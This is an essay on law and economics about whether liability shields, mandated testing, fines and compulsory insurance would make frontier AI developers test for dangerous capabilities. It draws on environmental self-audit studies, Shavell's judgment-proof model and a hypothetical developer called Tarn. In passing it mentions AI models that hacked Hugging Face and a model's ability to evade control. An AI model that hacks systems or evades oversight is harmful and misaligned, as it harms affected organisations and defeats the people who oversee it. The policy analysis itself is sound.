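The EPA's policy and a large group of state laws are the best evidence on whether this kind of exchange works. Companies can often check their own pollution more cheaply and thoroughly than an inspector can, but *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that they fear regulators will use what they find against them. Tarn's engineers have the same reason not to run a test for software flaws.

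States tried several solutions, mostly in the 1990s. One was privilege, which keeps a company's audit documents out of legal proceedings, usually on condition that the company diligently corrects what it finds. Another was immunity from penalties for violations the company reports. A third, copied from the EPA, was a reduced penalty under detailed conditions. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, count 43 states that adopted at least one of these. Twenty-two granted complete immunity, and all but two of those also granted privilege. Nineteen offered the reduced penalty.

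Guerrero and Innes compared toxic air emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, using 22,408 observations. They measured how an industry's emissions in a state changed when that state's law changed, after allowing for nationwide trends and differences such as industry size, state income and voting patterns. Privilege lowered emissions by about 16% of the average in one of their main models and by about 8% a year in another. Complete immunity raised them by about 12% and 4.5%, respectively.

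Their explanation matches the two sets of calculations for Tarn. Both protections encourage more companies to audit themselves, but also give those companies less reason to avoid violations. The extra auditing outweighed the loss of care under privilege, while the reverse was true under complete immunity. Limited reductions in penalties also seemed to lower emissions, most clearly when a state offered them only to small businesses, though not every estimate was statistically reliable. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), repeats the findings on privilege and complete immunity but does not mention the limited reductions.

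Almost every state that granted immunity also granted privilege, so the two estimates need to be combined. Adding them suggests that a state with both had emissions about 4% lower than a state with neither. The laws in those states may therefore have done a little good overall, but the states would apparently have done considerably better to grant privilege alone.

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, found a similar pattern in different data. She followed about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large quantities of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001, and estimated how likely each was to break the rules. Because inspectors find violations only where they look, she corrected for the chance of an inspection. A typical facility under the federal policy alone had an estimated 18% chance of a violation in a given year. The estimate was 15% in a state that also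 had privilege, 16% in a state with privilege and immunity, and 12% in a state with privilege, immunity and a policy of reduced penalties.

The one-point rise for immunity is weak evidence on its own. Stafford's table marks the effect as statistically significant, but the estimate is only one and a half times its standard error, which is too small by the usual standard. Her measure also counts a missing form the same as a leaking tank. Still, her study and Guerrero and Innes's agree on the direction of both effects, though they measured different things.

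Neither study had data on the audits themselves, because companies don't have to tell the EPA that they have an audit programme. The claim that privilege led to more auditing is therefore inferred from the fall in pollution and violations. The emissions figures come from the companies' own reports. States also had their own reasons for choosing their laws, and a state that granted immunity may have become friendlier to polluters in other ways at the same time. The studies could account for only some of this.

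#### Why the theory favours a discount over a waiver

Stafford's paper includes a simple model of how a lenient policy can make a company less careful. Suppose complying with a rule would cost a factory $50,000 and the expected fine for ignoring it is $60,000, so the factory complies. The state then offers a reduced fine to companies that audit themselves and confess, which brings the factory's total cost of auditing and confessing to $40,000. The factory now stops complying, finds its own violation and reports it. The state gets a quick clean-up of a violation that would not have happened under the old policy.

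Stafford points out that a regulator can make up for this, because inspectors who no longer need to visit that factory so often can visit deliberate offenders instead. Guerrero and Innes found that complete immunity raised the number of government inspections by 7% to 17%, which suggests that regulators did respond to immunity. The extra inspections presumably prevented some of the harm that immunity would otherwise have caused. A shield for AI developers would lack this safeguard unless the certifier or a regulator increased its checks.

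Economists have worked out what size of discount avoids the problem. Stafford describes a 1994 model by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell in which a company that confesses pays what it would have expected to pay if it had kept quiet. If the fine is $100,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, it pays $10,000. The company still has as much reason to avoid the violation, and the government saves the cost of finding it. Guerrero and Innes note that companies need a slightly larger discount if self-audits are expensive, but this doesn't justify waiving the fine entirely.

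For Tarn, the equivalent would be a scheme that charged each certified developer a fee based on the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. The developer would gain certainty and lower legal costs, and victims could draw on the money. No US bill has proposed this, and the fee would be hard to set when expected damages could be $19 million or $302 million.

#### Who took up the federal offer

The EPA's policy also shows how a liability shield works where liability is weak. In 2005 about 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation under it, while the agency inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million it regulated, according to Stafford's 2008 paper. A facility therefore had roughly a 2% chance of a federal inspection that year, although state inspectors made their own visits. At a 2% chance of discovery, a $100,000 fine has an expected cost of $2,000, and few companies would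 pay for an audit to avoid that. The policy's terms don't explain the low uptake, since 97% of the disclosures between 2001 and 2005 for which the agency had data earned a complete waiver.

The violations that companies disclosed were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared them with violations the government found itself, and questioned the EPA's claim that the policy was a success. Stafford describes their analysis of cases from 1994 to 1999 and says the typical disclosure concerned something like a missing report, as one would expect if companies confess when doing so carries little risk and stay quiet otherwise. In Stafford's own data on hazardous waste, the federal policy made no clear difference to compliance in most parts of the country.

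An AI developer could do the same. If a scheme rewarded it for every problem it disclosed, Tarn might report dozens of minor flaws and put off its software-flaw test until after the launch. A certifier that chose the tests would prevent this, which is a good reason to prefer certification to merely promising leniency for disclosure.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) gives a more favourable account of the federal policy. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement they received seemed justified. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found this improvement among facilities with clean records but no evidence of it among those with a history of problems. They also found that regulators had, on average, reduced their scrutiny of self-policing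 facilities.

This result fits the participation calculations above. A voluntary scheme can identify companies that mean what they say and help a regulator decide which companies it need not inspect. It seems to do much less to reform the others. That limits its value for frontier AI, where one careless developer could do more harm than several careful ones prevent.

#### How far the comparison goes

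The environmental laws protected companies from government penalties, whereas an AI shield would protect developers from lawsuits by people they injured. Pollution is also frequent and measurable, so researchers could observe the laws' effects within a few years. An AI shield that made a developer slightly less careful might have no visible effect for a decade and then contribute to a disaster.

The comparison with environmental audits may understate the benefits of testing AI models. A factory's audit usually finds a violation that has already happened, but a test before release can find a danger while the developer can still remove it. If testing prevents much more harm than environmental audits do, even a generous liability shield could be worth granting. No existing evidence shows how large that difference is.

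The most useful finding for legislators is that privilege, which protects the test rather than the company, did well in both studies. It would answer Tarn's worry that its own report would help the hospital prove its case. The hospital could still sue and use any other evidence, but it might lose the only proof that Tarn knew about the danger. However, environmental privilege did not cover information that the law also required a company to report. Under a similar rule, victims could still use what Tarn had to publish under SB 53.

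### Cybersecurity safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is closer to the AI proposals because it deals with tort suits over harm that criminals cause. If hackers steal customers' data, the business can raise an affirmative defence to a claim that it failed to take reasonable security measures. It has to show that its written cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The business chooses the framework, and nobody checks its programme in advance.

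Some other states later wrote narrower versions. Connecticut's 2021 law removes only punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses, and it does not protect a business that was grossly negligent. Utah's 2021 law gives a full defence, but not to a business that knew of a specific threat, failed to act in a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Much like the 10% chance in Tarn's case, Utah's exception gives a protected company a reason to act on new dangers that its written programme did not foresee.

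There appears to be no good study of whether any of these laws made data safer. Ohio keeps no register of businesses that rely on the defence, and a business has no reason to mention it until someone sues, so researchers can't easily tell which ones do. Many companies that serve Ohio also serve every other state and would probably run one security programme for all of them. Counts of data breaches depend on whether companies discover and report them. Most suits settle, so it is hard to know how often the defence changed the result.

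Ohio's law also rewards companies for work they would have done anyway. Banks and hospitals already had to protect personal data under federal law, and the act lets them qualify for the defence by complying with those rules, so they had to do little extra. A small manufacturer with no such duty might have written its first security programme because of the act, which would be a gain, but nobody has counted how many did.

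A useful study would compare similar companies in Ohio and elsewhere before and after 2018, measuring both their security practices and their losses. This design would not work for frontier AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas Stafford had 9,500 facilities to compare. Researchers would have to look for more direct evidence from the developers' work, such as how many dangerous capabilities certified developers found before release and what they did about them.

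## Does the threat of lawsuits deter harms no company could pay for?

The calculations for Tarn so far assume that it can pay whatever it owes, but no company could pay for the worst harms that lawmakers worry about. If Tarn owes more than it has, it goes bankrupt, and its owners lose the same amount whether the shortfall is $1 million or $1 trillion. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

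### A company can lose only what it has

The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell explained that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves him owing $100,000 the same as one that leaves him owing $30,000. He applied the same reasoning to companies, using the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. Because the utility can lose no more than $100 million, it might build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

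Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the company's choice into a formula. In simplified form, the company picks its spending on care, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm, which falls as spending rises, *H* is the size of the harm, and *A* is the company's assets. The term min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*. The cost to society is always *H*.

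Suppose that thorough testing would cost Tarn $1 billion and, by revealing problems it could fix, cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm to society would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, a saving of five times the cost of the tests. But if Tarn has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss would fall by just $250 million, from $500 million to $250 million, so it would skip the tests. Tarn would need to have $200 billion at stake to break even.

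These figures are invented, and a 1% chance of such a disaster may be far too high. But whatever the chance, Tarn can pay for only a twentieth of the harm, so it gets only a twentieth of the benefit of preventing it.

### Why negligence law does somewhat better

These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing. If a court accepted the tests as proof of care, running them would remove Tarn's whole 1% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected saving of $500 million, and the break-even point would fall to $100 billion. For this reason, Shavell concluded that the problem is milder under negligence, and that some companies will take proper care even though they could not pay for the harm.

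He assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, which makes care slightly cheaper under strict liability. That effect is worth only about $5 million for Tarn because its chance of disaster is small.

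Doubt about the law matters much more. Shavell's full formula also multiplies the damages by the chance that victims sue, and the chance that they win can be included in the same way. Under the higher of the earlier odds for the waterworks case, victims would beat a careless Tarn about 38% of the time, and Tarn would test only if it had at least about $265 billion at stake. Under the lower odds, they would win 2.4% of the time. Even a company that could pay the full $1 trillion would then expect to lose only $240 million by skipping the tests, so the threat of lawsuits would not lead any company to run them.

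### Are the largest developers rich enough?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked whether frontier developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He estimates that this is about the most insurance any company can buy. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, because each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups plausibly could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025, because it might have raised the money from them or they might have rushed to sell.

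Valuations have risen since then. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A company worth $850 billion would save about $4.25 billion by running the tests in the example, so it would run them. A company worth $1.4 trillion would have as much reason to run them as society does. On these figures, the threat of lawsuits would be enough to make the richest developers run the tests.

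But a valuation measures what a company's owners could lose, which may be much more than its victims could collect. Trout notes that most of a start-up's value lies in its staff and in assets such as algorithms and branding, which are often hard to sell when a company fails. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board removed Sam Altman. If a disaster destroyed 80% of an $850 billion company's value, $170 billion would remain. Lenders with a claim on its data centres would collect first, and victims of a $1 trillion harm would recover at most 17 cents on the dollar.

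A collapse like that would also change how much lawsuits add to deterrence. The owners would lose $680 billion even if nobody could sue, and avoiding that loss alone would make the tests worth $3.4 billion to them. Lawsuits would add only $850 million to that value. For a very valuable company, then, fear of being ruined by the disaster itself might provide most of the deterrence.

That fear depends on customers and investors tracing the harm to the company and punishing it. OpenAI was seeking a higher valuation about two months after its models hacked Hugging Face, which suggests investors had not punished it much, though the hack did far less damage than a catastrophe would. Owners who expected the government to rescue an important company would also have less to fear.

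A high valuation leaves several gaps:

- **Larger harms.** A company worth $850 billion loses no more from a $10 trillion harm than from an $850 billion one. If a $1 billion safeguard cut the chance of the larger harm by a tenth of a percentage point, society would save $10 billion and the company $850 million, so the company would not pay for it.
- **Delay.** If testing let a competitor get ahead and cost an $850 billion company 1% of its value, the delay would cost it $8.5 billion, twice what the tests would save it.
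- **Smaller developers.** Trout's 2025 figures put the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion. A company of that size would save $30 million by running a $1 billion set of tests. Its models may be less dangerous than the leaders', but smaller companies tend to reach the leaders' past capabilities as computing gets cheaper.
- **Subsidiaries.** A rich company could do its riskiest work through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay, which Shavell lists among the remedies, but victims can't count on it.

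Trout thinks that competition for market share distorts developers' decisions at least as much as a shortage of assets does. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, though he admits this is a gut feeling. He also cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The reports cover only some releases and the survey measures opinions, but both are consistent with weak deterrence.

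### How much deterrence would a shield remove?

If lawsuits do little to deter a $1 trillion harm, legislators should not rely on them to prevent one, but a shield against such lawsuits would also remove little deterrence. With $50 billion at stake, the tests are worth $250 million to Tarn, compared with $5 billion to society. A shield would remove Tarn's $250 million incentive, but Tarn would skip the tests with or without a shield.

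According to Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung saw tort law as mostly a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Shavell's 1983 model supports this view up to a point. In that model, regulation alone works as well as regulation and liability together when companies have too little to lose or victims too rarely sue. That result would justify shielding companies from liability only if mandatory testing had already replaced the lawsuits.

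Few people defend a shield in exactly these terms, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues come close in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). They point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can buy, and suggest that similar caps could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. Nuclear power is a weak precedent for a voluntary scheme, because nobody can run a plant without a federal licence. Kierans and colleagues also note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. Ball's framework would usually protect a certified AI developer in that situation.

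The argument also supports a much narrower shield than the one in Illinois's SB 3444, which would have covered some harms that a developer could pay for. With $50 billion, Tarn could pay for a $5 billion harm in full, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it every reason to prevent one, and SB 3444 would have removed that threat. Capping damages at the most a developer could pay would remove no deterrence, so a cap near its full worth fits the argument better than immunity does.

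The argument gets weaker as developers get richer. For a company worth $850 billion, a liability shield would remove $4.25 billion of deterrence, or 85% of the tests' value to society, unless the disaster would have ruined the company anyway.

A shield also works differently if a company must run these particular tests to get it. The table shows, for three levels of Tarn's wealth, how much it would save by running the $1 billion tests. It assumes that victims sue and win whenever the law allows.

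| | $50 billion at stake | $150 billion at stake | $850 billion at stake | Tarn tests if it has at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | $250 million | $750 million | $4.25 billion | $200 billion |
| **Negligence, with testing as proof of care** | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $100 billion |
| **Full shield that requires the tests** | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $100 billion |
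| **Full shield that does not require them** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Never tests |
| **Strict liability and a certain $1 million fine for not testing** | $251 million | $751 million | $4.25 billion | $199.8 billion |

A liability shield that requires the tests gives Tarn the same incentive as a perfectly working negligence rule, because under either one a company that tests owes nothing. If the law would otherwise impose strict liability, the shield could persuade a company with $150 billion at stake to test. It would not persuade a company with $50 billion at stake, because protection from a 1% chance of losing that much is worth only $500 million.

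If Tarn could get the liability shield another way, such as by publishing the documents that SB 3444 required, running the tests would not reduce its liability.

### Can a fine do what lawsuits can't?

A $1 million fine, the usual maximum for a first violation under the state laws, barely changes Tarn's choice. But a fine has an advantage over damages because the state can impose it for skipping the test, before anyone is hurt, and can set it at an amount the company can pay.

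Under strict liability, with $50 billion at stake, Tarn would test if it were certain to be fined more than $750 million for not testing. If it had only a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion, or 3% of what it owns. The largest European fines could come fairly close to $750 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. At the federal Risk Evaluation Act's minimum penalty of $1 million a day, Tarn would have to break the law for more than two years to owe $750 million. If a shield had already removed the threat of lawsuits, the fine would have to cover the full $1 billion cost of the tests.

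A mandate can be enforced by blocking the release of untested models as well as by fines. If a court or regulator had that power and Tarn expected to earn $3 billion from a release, Tarn would pay $1 billion for the tests, however little it had to lose in court. Companies may also obey a law with small penalties because they want to keep the trust of customers and investors.

Shavell considers two other remedies. The first is the threat of prison, which can influence managers when the threat to the company's assets is too weak, but imprisonment is costly for society. The second is a law requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, which would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars in losses, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. Very few companies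 could meet a rule requiring frontier developers to hold $1 trillion in assets.

Regulators know less than developers about how dangerous each activity is. In Shavell's model, the regulator has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the riskiest. If the regulator requires the wrong tests, a fine big enough to make a company run them would achieve little. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to run. For frontier AI, developers' knowledge is a reason to use liability, but their inability to pay for a catastrophe is a reason to regulate.

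### Charging companies for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI, even though he thinks most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes for which no court could make a developer pay. He proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

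Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), announcing a talk he gave that February, lists two other parts of his plan. Developers would face strict liability and would have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Punitive damages might apply in a case like the Hugging Face hack. Damages could probably compensate everyone the hack harmed, but a similar failure in a more capable model might do more harm than anyone could pay for. Under Weil's plan, the developer would pay for some of that larger risk as well as for the harm from the hack.

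The idea works in theory. Tarn has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion harm but could pay only $50 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm uncovered. If Tarn could expect one smaller incident of the same kind before any catastrophe, a punitive award of $9.5 billion for that incident would make it bear the full risk. If the tests also halved the chance of the smaller incident, they would be worth about $5 billion to Tarn, as much as to society.

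But if the chance of a smaller incident were only 10%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which Tarn couldn't pay. Weil's plan therefore suits dangers that often cause smaller incidents first, and would do little about a danger whose first serious incident was the catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. A jury that put it at 0.1% instead of 1% would award about a tenth as much.

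Weil also acknowledges that companies might eliminate the warning incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, Tarn might spend $100 million on software that stops minor break-ins and do nothing about a model's ability to evade control. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable one. This limit is sensible, but the two sides would have to argue about it in every case.

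Current law greatly limits punitive damages, so legislators would probably have to authorise awards of this size. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, says that most objections to it come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political prospects.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld raises an objection that doesn't depend on either doubt. Many injured people already have health insurance, so making companies strictly liable would insure the same injuries twice, and the public would pay for both through higher prices. The extra cost could outweigh the gain in safety. The objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which ordinary insurance covers poorly.

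In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also accepted that liability is poorly suited to encouraging safety research that benefits everyone. If Tarn spent $1 billion on research that made every company's models safer, it would reduce only its own lawsuit costs.

### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Developers have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for insuring Tarn against the $1 trillion harm would be $10 billion, or 1% of the possible loss. But 95% of that premium would cover losses that Tarn would never bear, because it would already be bankrupt. Shavell showed that companies with few assets may therefore rationally buy no insurance, which is why Weil's plan would make it compulsory.

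Compulsory insurance would work well if insurers could tell whether Tarn had tested. They would charge $10 billion if it hadn't and $5 billion if it had, so spending $1 billion on testing would cut Tarn's premium by $5 billion. If insurers couldn't tell, they would charge the same either way, and Tarn would save nothing by testing. It would then take less care than an uninsured company, which would have its own $50 billion to protect. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion about insurers who can't observe how careful their customers are, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*.

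In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could observe the risk in AI. They base their argument on cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents. Cyber insurers had little data because the law didn't require companies to report most attacks, and criminals kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

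Cyber insurers also struggled to judge how well a company protected itself. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because customers and brokers resisted closer inspection. They usually set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that improved its security often paid no less. Lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the information came out in court. As a result, insurers helped customers limit their legal liability without making attacks less likely.

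Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have at least as much trouble with most of these problems. Car crashes are visible and frequent enough to measure, but a victim of malware may never learn that an AI model wrote it. There is also little agreement about which safeguards work, and one widely used model could cause losses for many customers at once. They therefore prefer reporting laws like California's SB 53, which give insurers and governments better data.

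Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful about the same industry. It argues that insurers' nervousness about hacking in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say they often lack good evidence about which measures work best. Insurers can probably spread a safeguard that is easy to specify and check. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities is harder to check, because a developer can run the test badly.

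Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence also comes from insurers with thousands of customers, many of them too small to inspect closely. An insurer with five frontier developers as customers could inspect each one closely. Trout therefore proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers. Legislators would require developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would not let a developer rely on an insurer it alone owned. He doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without a law. His plan would create business for AI insurance specialists like his employer, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

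The available money would still fall far short of a $1 trillion harm. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and that capital also has to cover every other kind of accident. If Tarn had to buy a $20 billion policy that paid out once its own assets were gone, and the insurer could see whether Tarn had tested, the tests would be worth $350 million to Tarn instead of $250 million, which is still too little for it to run them.

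For disasters that private insurance cannot cover, Trout suggests that the government could act as the insurer and charge each developer according to its risk. Developers would pay before any disaster, so their lack of assets afterwards would not weaken their incentive to reduce risk. However, the government would need a good estimate of each developer's risk, which is the information regulators find hardest to get.

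Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a liability shield covered the worst harms, the insurer would have nothing to pay for them and no reason to ask whether the developer had tested for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a draft policy report for California, argues that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

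### What insurers cover now

Trout found in 2025 that very few insurance policies expressly covered AI-specific dangers, though that was beginning to change. Developers relied instead on three ordinary kinds of insurance. Technology errors and omissions policies might pay if a faulty AI agent gave wrong information or put a bug in a customer's software. General liability policies might pay if AI in a physical product injured someone. Some cyber policies might pay if a developer's model created a security weakness. Insurance brokers expected these policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

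Insurance is less likely to cover catastrophes than smaller harms. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer would probably cite the infrastructure exclusion if the waterworks victims sued Tarn. Policies also limit how much they pay for a single incident, which would leave most of a very large loss uncovered.

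Insurers have since moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies as well. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal" because insurers are refusing to cover AI instead of setting standards for using it safely.

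The exclusions may matter most to start-ups and to businesses that use AI. Trout notes that corporate customers practically require developers to have general liability and cyber insurance, so a young company that couldn't buy it might lose sales even if its model was safe. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can do without insurance for most claims, and may be more careful if it has to pay them itself. People injured by a small developer whose insurer has excluded AI may collect very little.

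## Can testing be required while liability is kept?

Legislators could make Tarn test its frontier models and still let the hospital and the waterworks victims sue. Restaurants have to pass health inspections, and customers who get food poisoning there can still sue. American law treats cars, aircraft and most medicines in much the same way, with regulators setting rules in advance and courts awarding damages afterwards.

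### When the combination works better

Steven Shavell's 1984 model of liability and regulation also explains why a legislature might want both. Lawsuits deter too little when victims recover only part of their losses, and a regulator's single standard can't suit every company. With both, the standard makes every company take some care, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous ones to take more.

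Suppose basic tests cost a developer $10 million a year and thorough tests cost $40 million. One developer's fairly safe models would cause $25 million of harm a year with no tests, $10 million with basic tests and $5 million with thorough ones. A second developer's more dangerous models would cause $150 million, $100 million and $40 million respectively. Victims who can sue recover 60% of their losses.

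| | Safer developer runs | More dangerous developer runs | Yearly cost of tests and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawsuits only** | No tests | Thorough tests | $105 million |
| **Thorough tests required, no lawsuits** | Thorough tests | Thorough tests | $125 million |
| **Basic tests required, lawsuits kept** | Basic tests | Thorough tests | $100 million |
| **Basic tests required, no lawsuits** | Basic tests | Basic tests | $130 million |

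With lawsuits alone, the safer developer skips the tests, because basic ones would cut its damages by only $9 million. The more dangerous developer pays an extra $30 million for thorough tests because they save it $36 million in damages. A mandate without lawsuits has to be strict enough for the more dangerous developer, so it makes the safer one spend $30 million to prevent $5 million of harm. Combining a mandate with liability avoids both the skipped tests and the excessive spending.

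Shavell's general result is that a regulator should require less when lawsuits remain possible than when they don't, so a legislature that takes away lawsuits needs a stricter mandate. A light mandate with a liability shield is the most expensive of the four options in the table.

Combining required testing with liability works only if victims can recover enough of their losses. In this example, the more dangerous developer runs only basic tests if victims recover less than half. If they could recover only 5%, because most of the harm came from a catastrophe the company couldn't pay for, lawsuits would not make either developer do more than the law required. The regulator should then require thorough tests from both.

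Frontier AI can cause harms that a developer could pay for and harms too large for it to cover. Tarn could pay the hospital, so the hospital's right to sue is useful, but only a strict mandate is likely to make Tarn test for a $1 trillion disaster that it could not pay for. A legislature can write a strict rule for catastrophic dangers without tightening the rules on everything else.

Shavell's model assumes that a regulator sets the same requirement for every company, which fits frontier AI less well. With so few developers, a regulator could study each one and set different requirements, so a mandate without liability would work better than it does in the model. But the regulator would still know less than the developers' engineers, and lawsuits give a company a reason to act on what its engineers know by making it pay for dangers it ignored.

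Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason for using both liability and regulation. Companies often don't know how much care a court will demand. If they are slightly unsure, they may take more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra care makes them much less likely to be held liable. If they are very unsure, extra care reduces that risk only a little, so they may take too little. A minimum standard corrects the second mistake. It can be set below the ideal level of care, since the threat of lawsuits still pushes companies above it.

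Developers are very unsure how courts would rule, as the gap between a 2.4% and a 38% chance of losing the waterworks case illustrates. The reports of rushed safety tests that Trout cites also suggest that developers take too little care. But if some are delaying useful products because they fear unpredictable juries, a narrow safe harbour might help them, while a mandate would not. This is the best economic argument for giving compliant companies some protection.

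### How courts treat the two together

Courts already have rules for combining regulation and liability. The American Law Institute's third restatement of tort law summarises these rules and tries to improve them. Under the restatement, a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim. Obeying the statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that a careful person would have done more.

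The rule on breach would give Tarn's victims only limited help. The hospital's loss is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that the legislature did not intend the act to protect against such losses. The waterworks case has enough victims to meet the threshold, but the act does not cover an attack that a person directs step by step.

Courts are also reluctant to infer carelessness from a failure to get a licence or file a document. In 1926 New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not prove he had treated his patient carelessly. A developer that failed to file a disclosure statement could make the same argument. Even if Tarn had skipped a test the law required, the victims would still have to show that running it would have prevented the attack.

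Under the rule on compliance, a court can find someone careless for omitting a precaution that legislators didn't think of, but not for failing to do something the law forbids. If a privacy statute barred Tarn from reading its users' messages, the victims could not blame it for not reading them.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force because American courts consider what was reasonable, not only what was common. In their example, a court in 1932 faulted a tugboat owner for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of safety governance can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. That research reports professional opinion, not verdicts, but it suggests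 that a developer can gain some legal benefit from testing without a statutory shield.

### When approval ends the lawsuit

A legislature can make an exception to the ordinary rule by letting a regulator's approval block a liability claim. American law does this for some medical devices but not for most prescription drugs.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic, whose balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery when a doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and a 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that a jury verdict would be such a requirement. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the federal rules.

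The depth of the FDA's review mattered to the decision. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for this kind of approval. In 1996 the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that reached the market through a quicker review, on which the agency spent an average of 20 hours. In that review, the agency mainly checked whether the pacemaker resembled an existing one, not whether it was safe.

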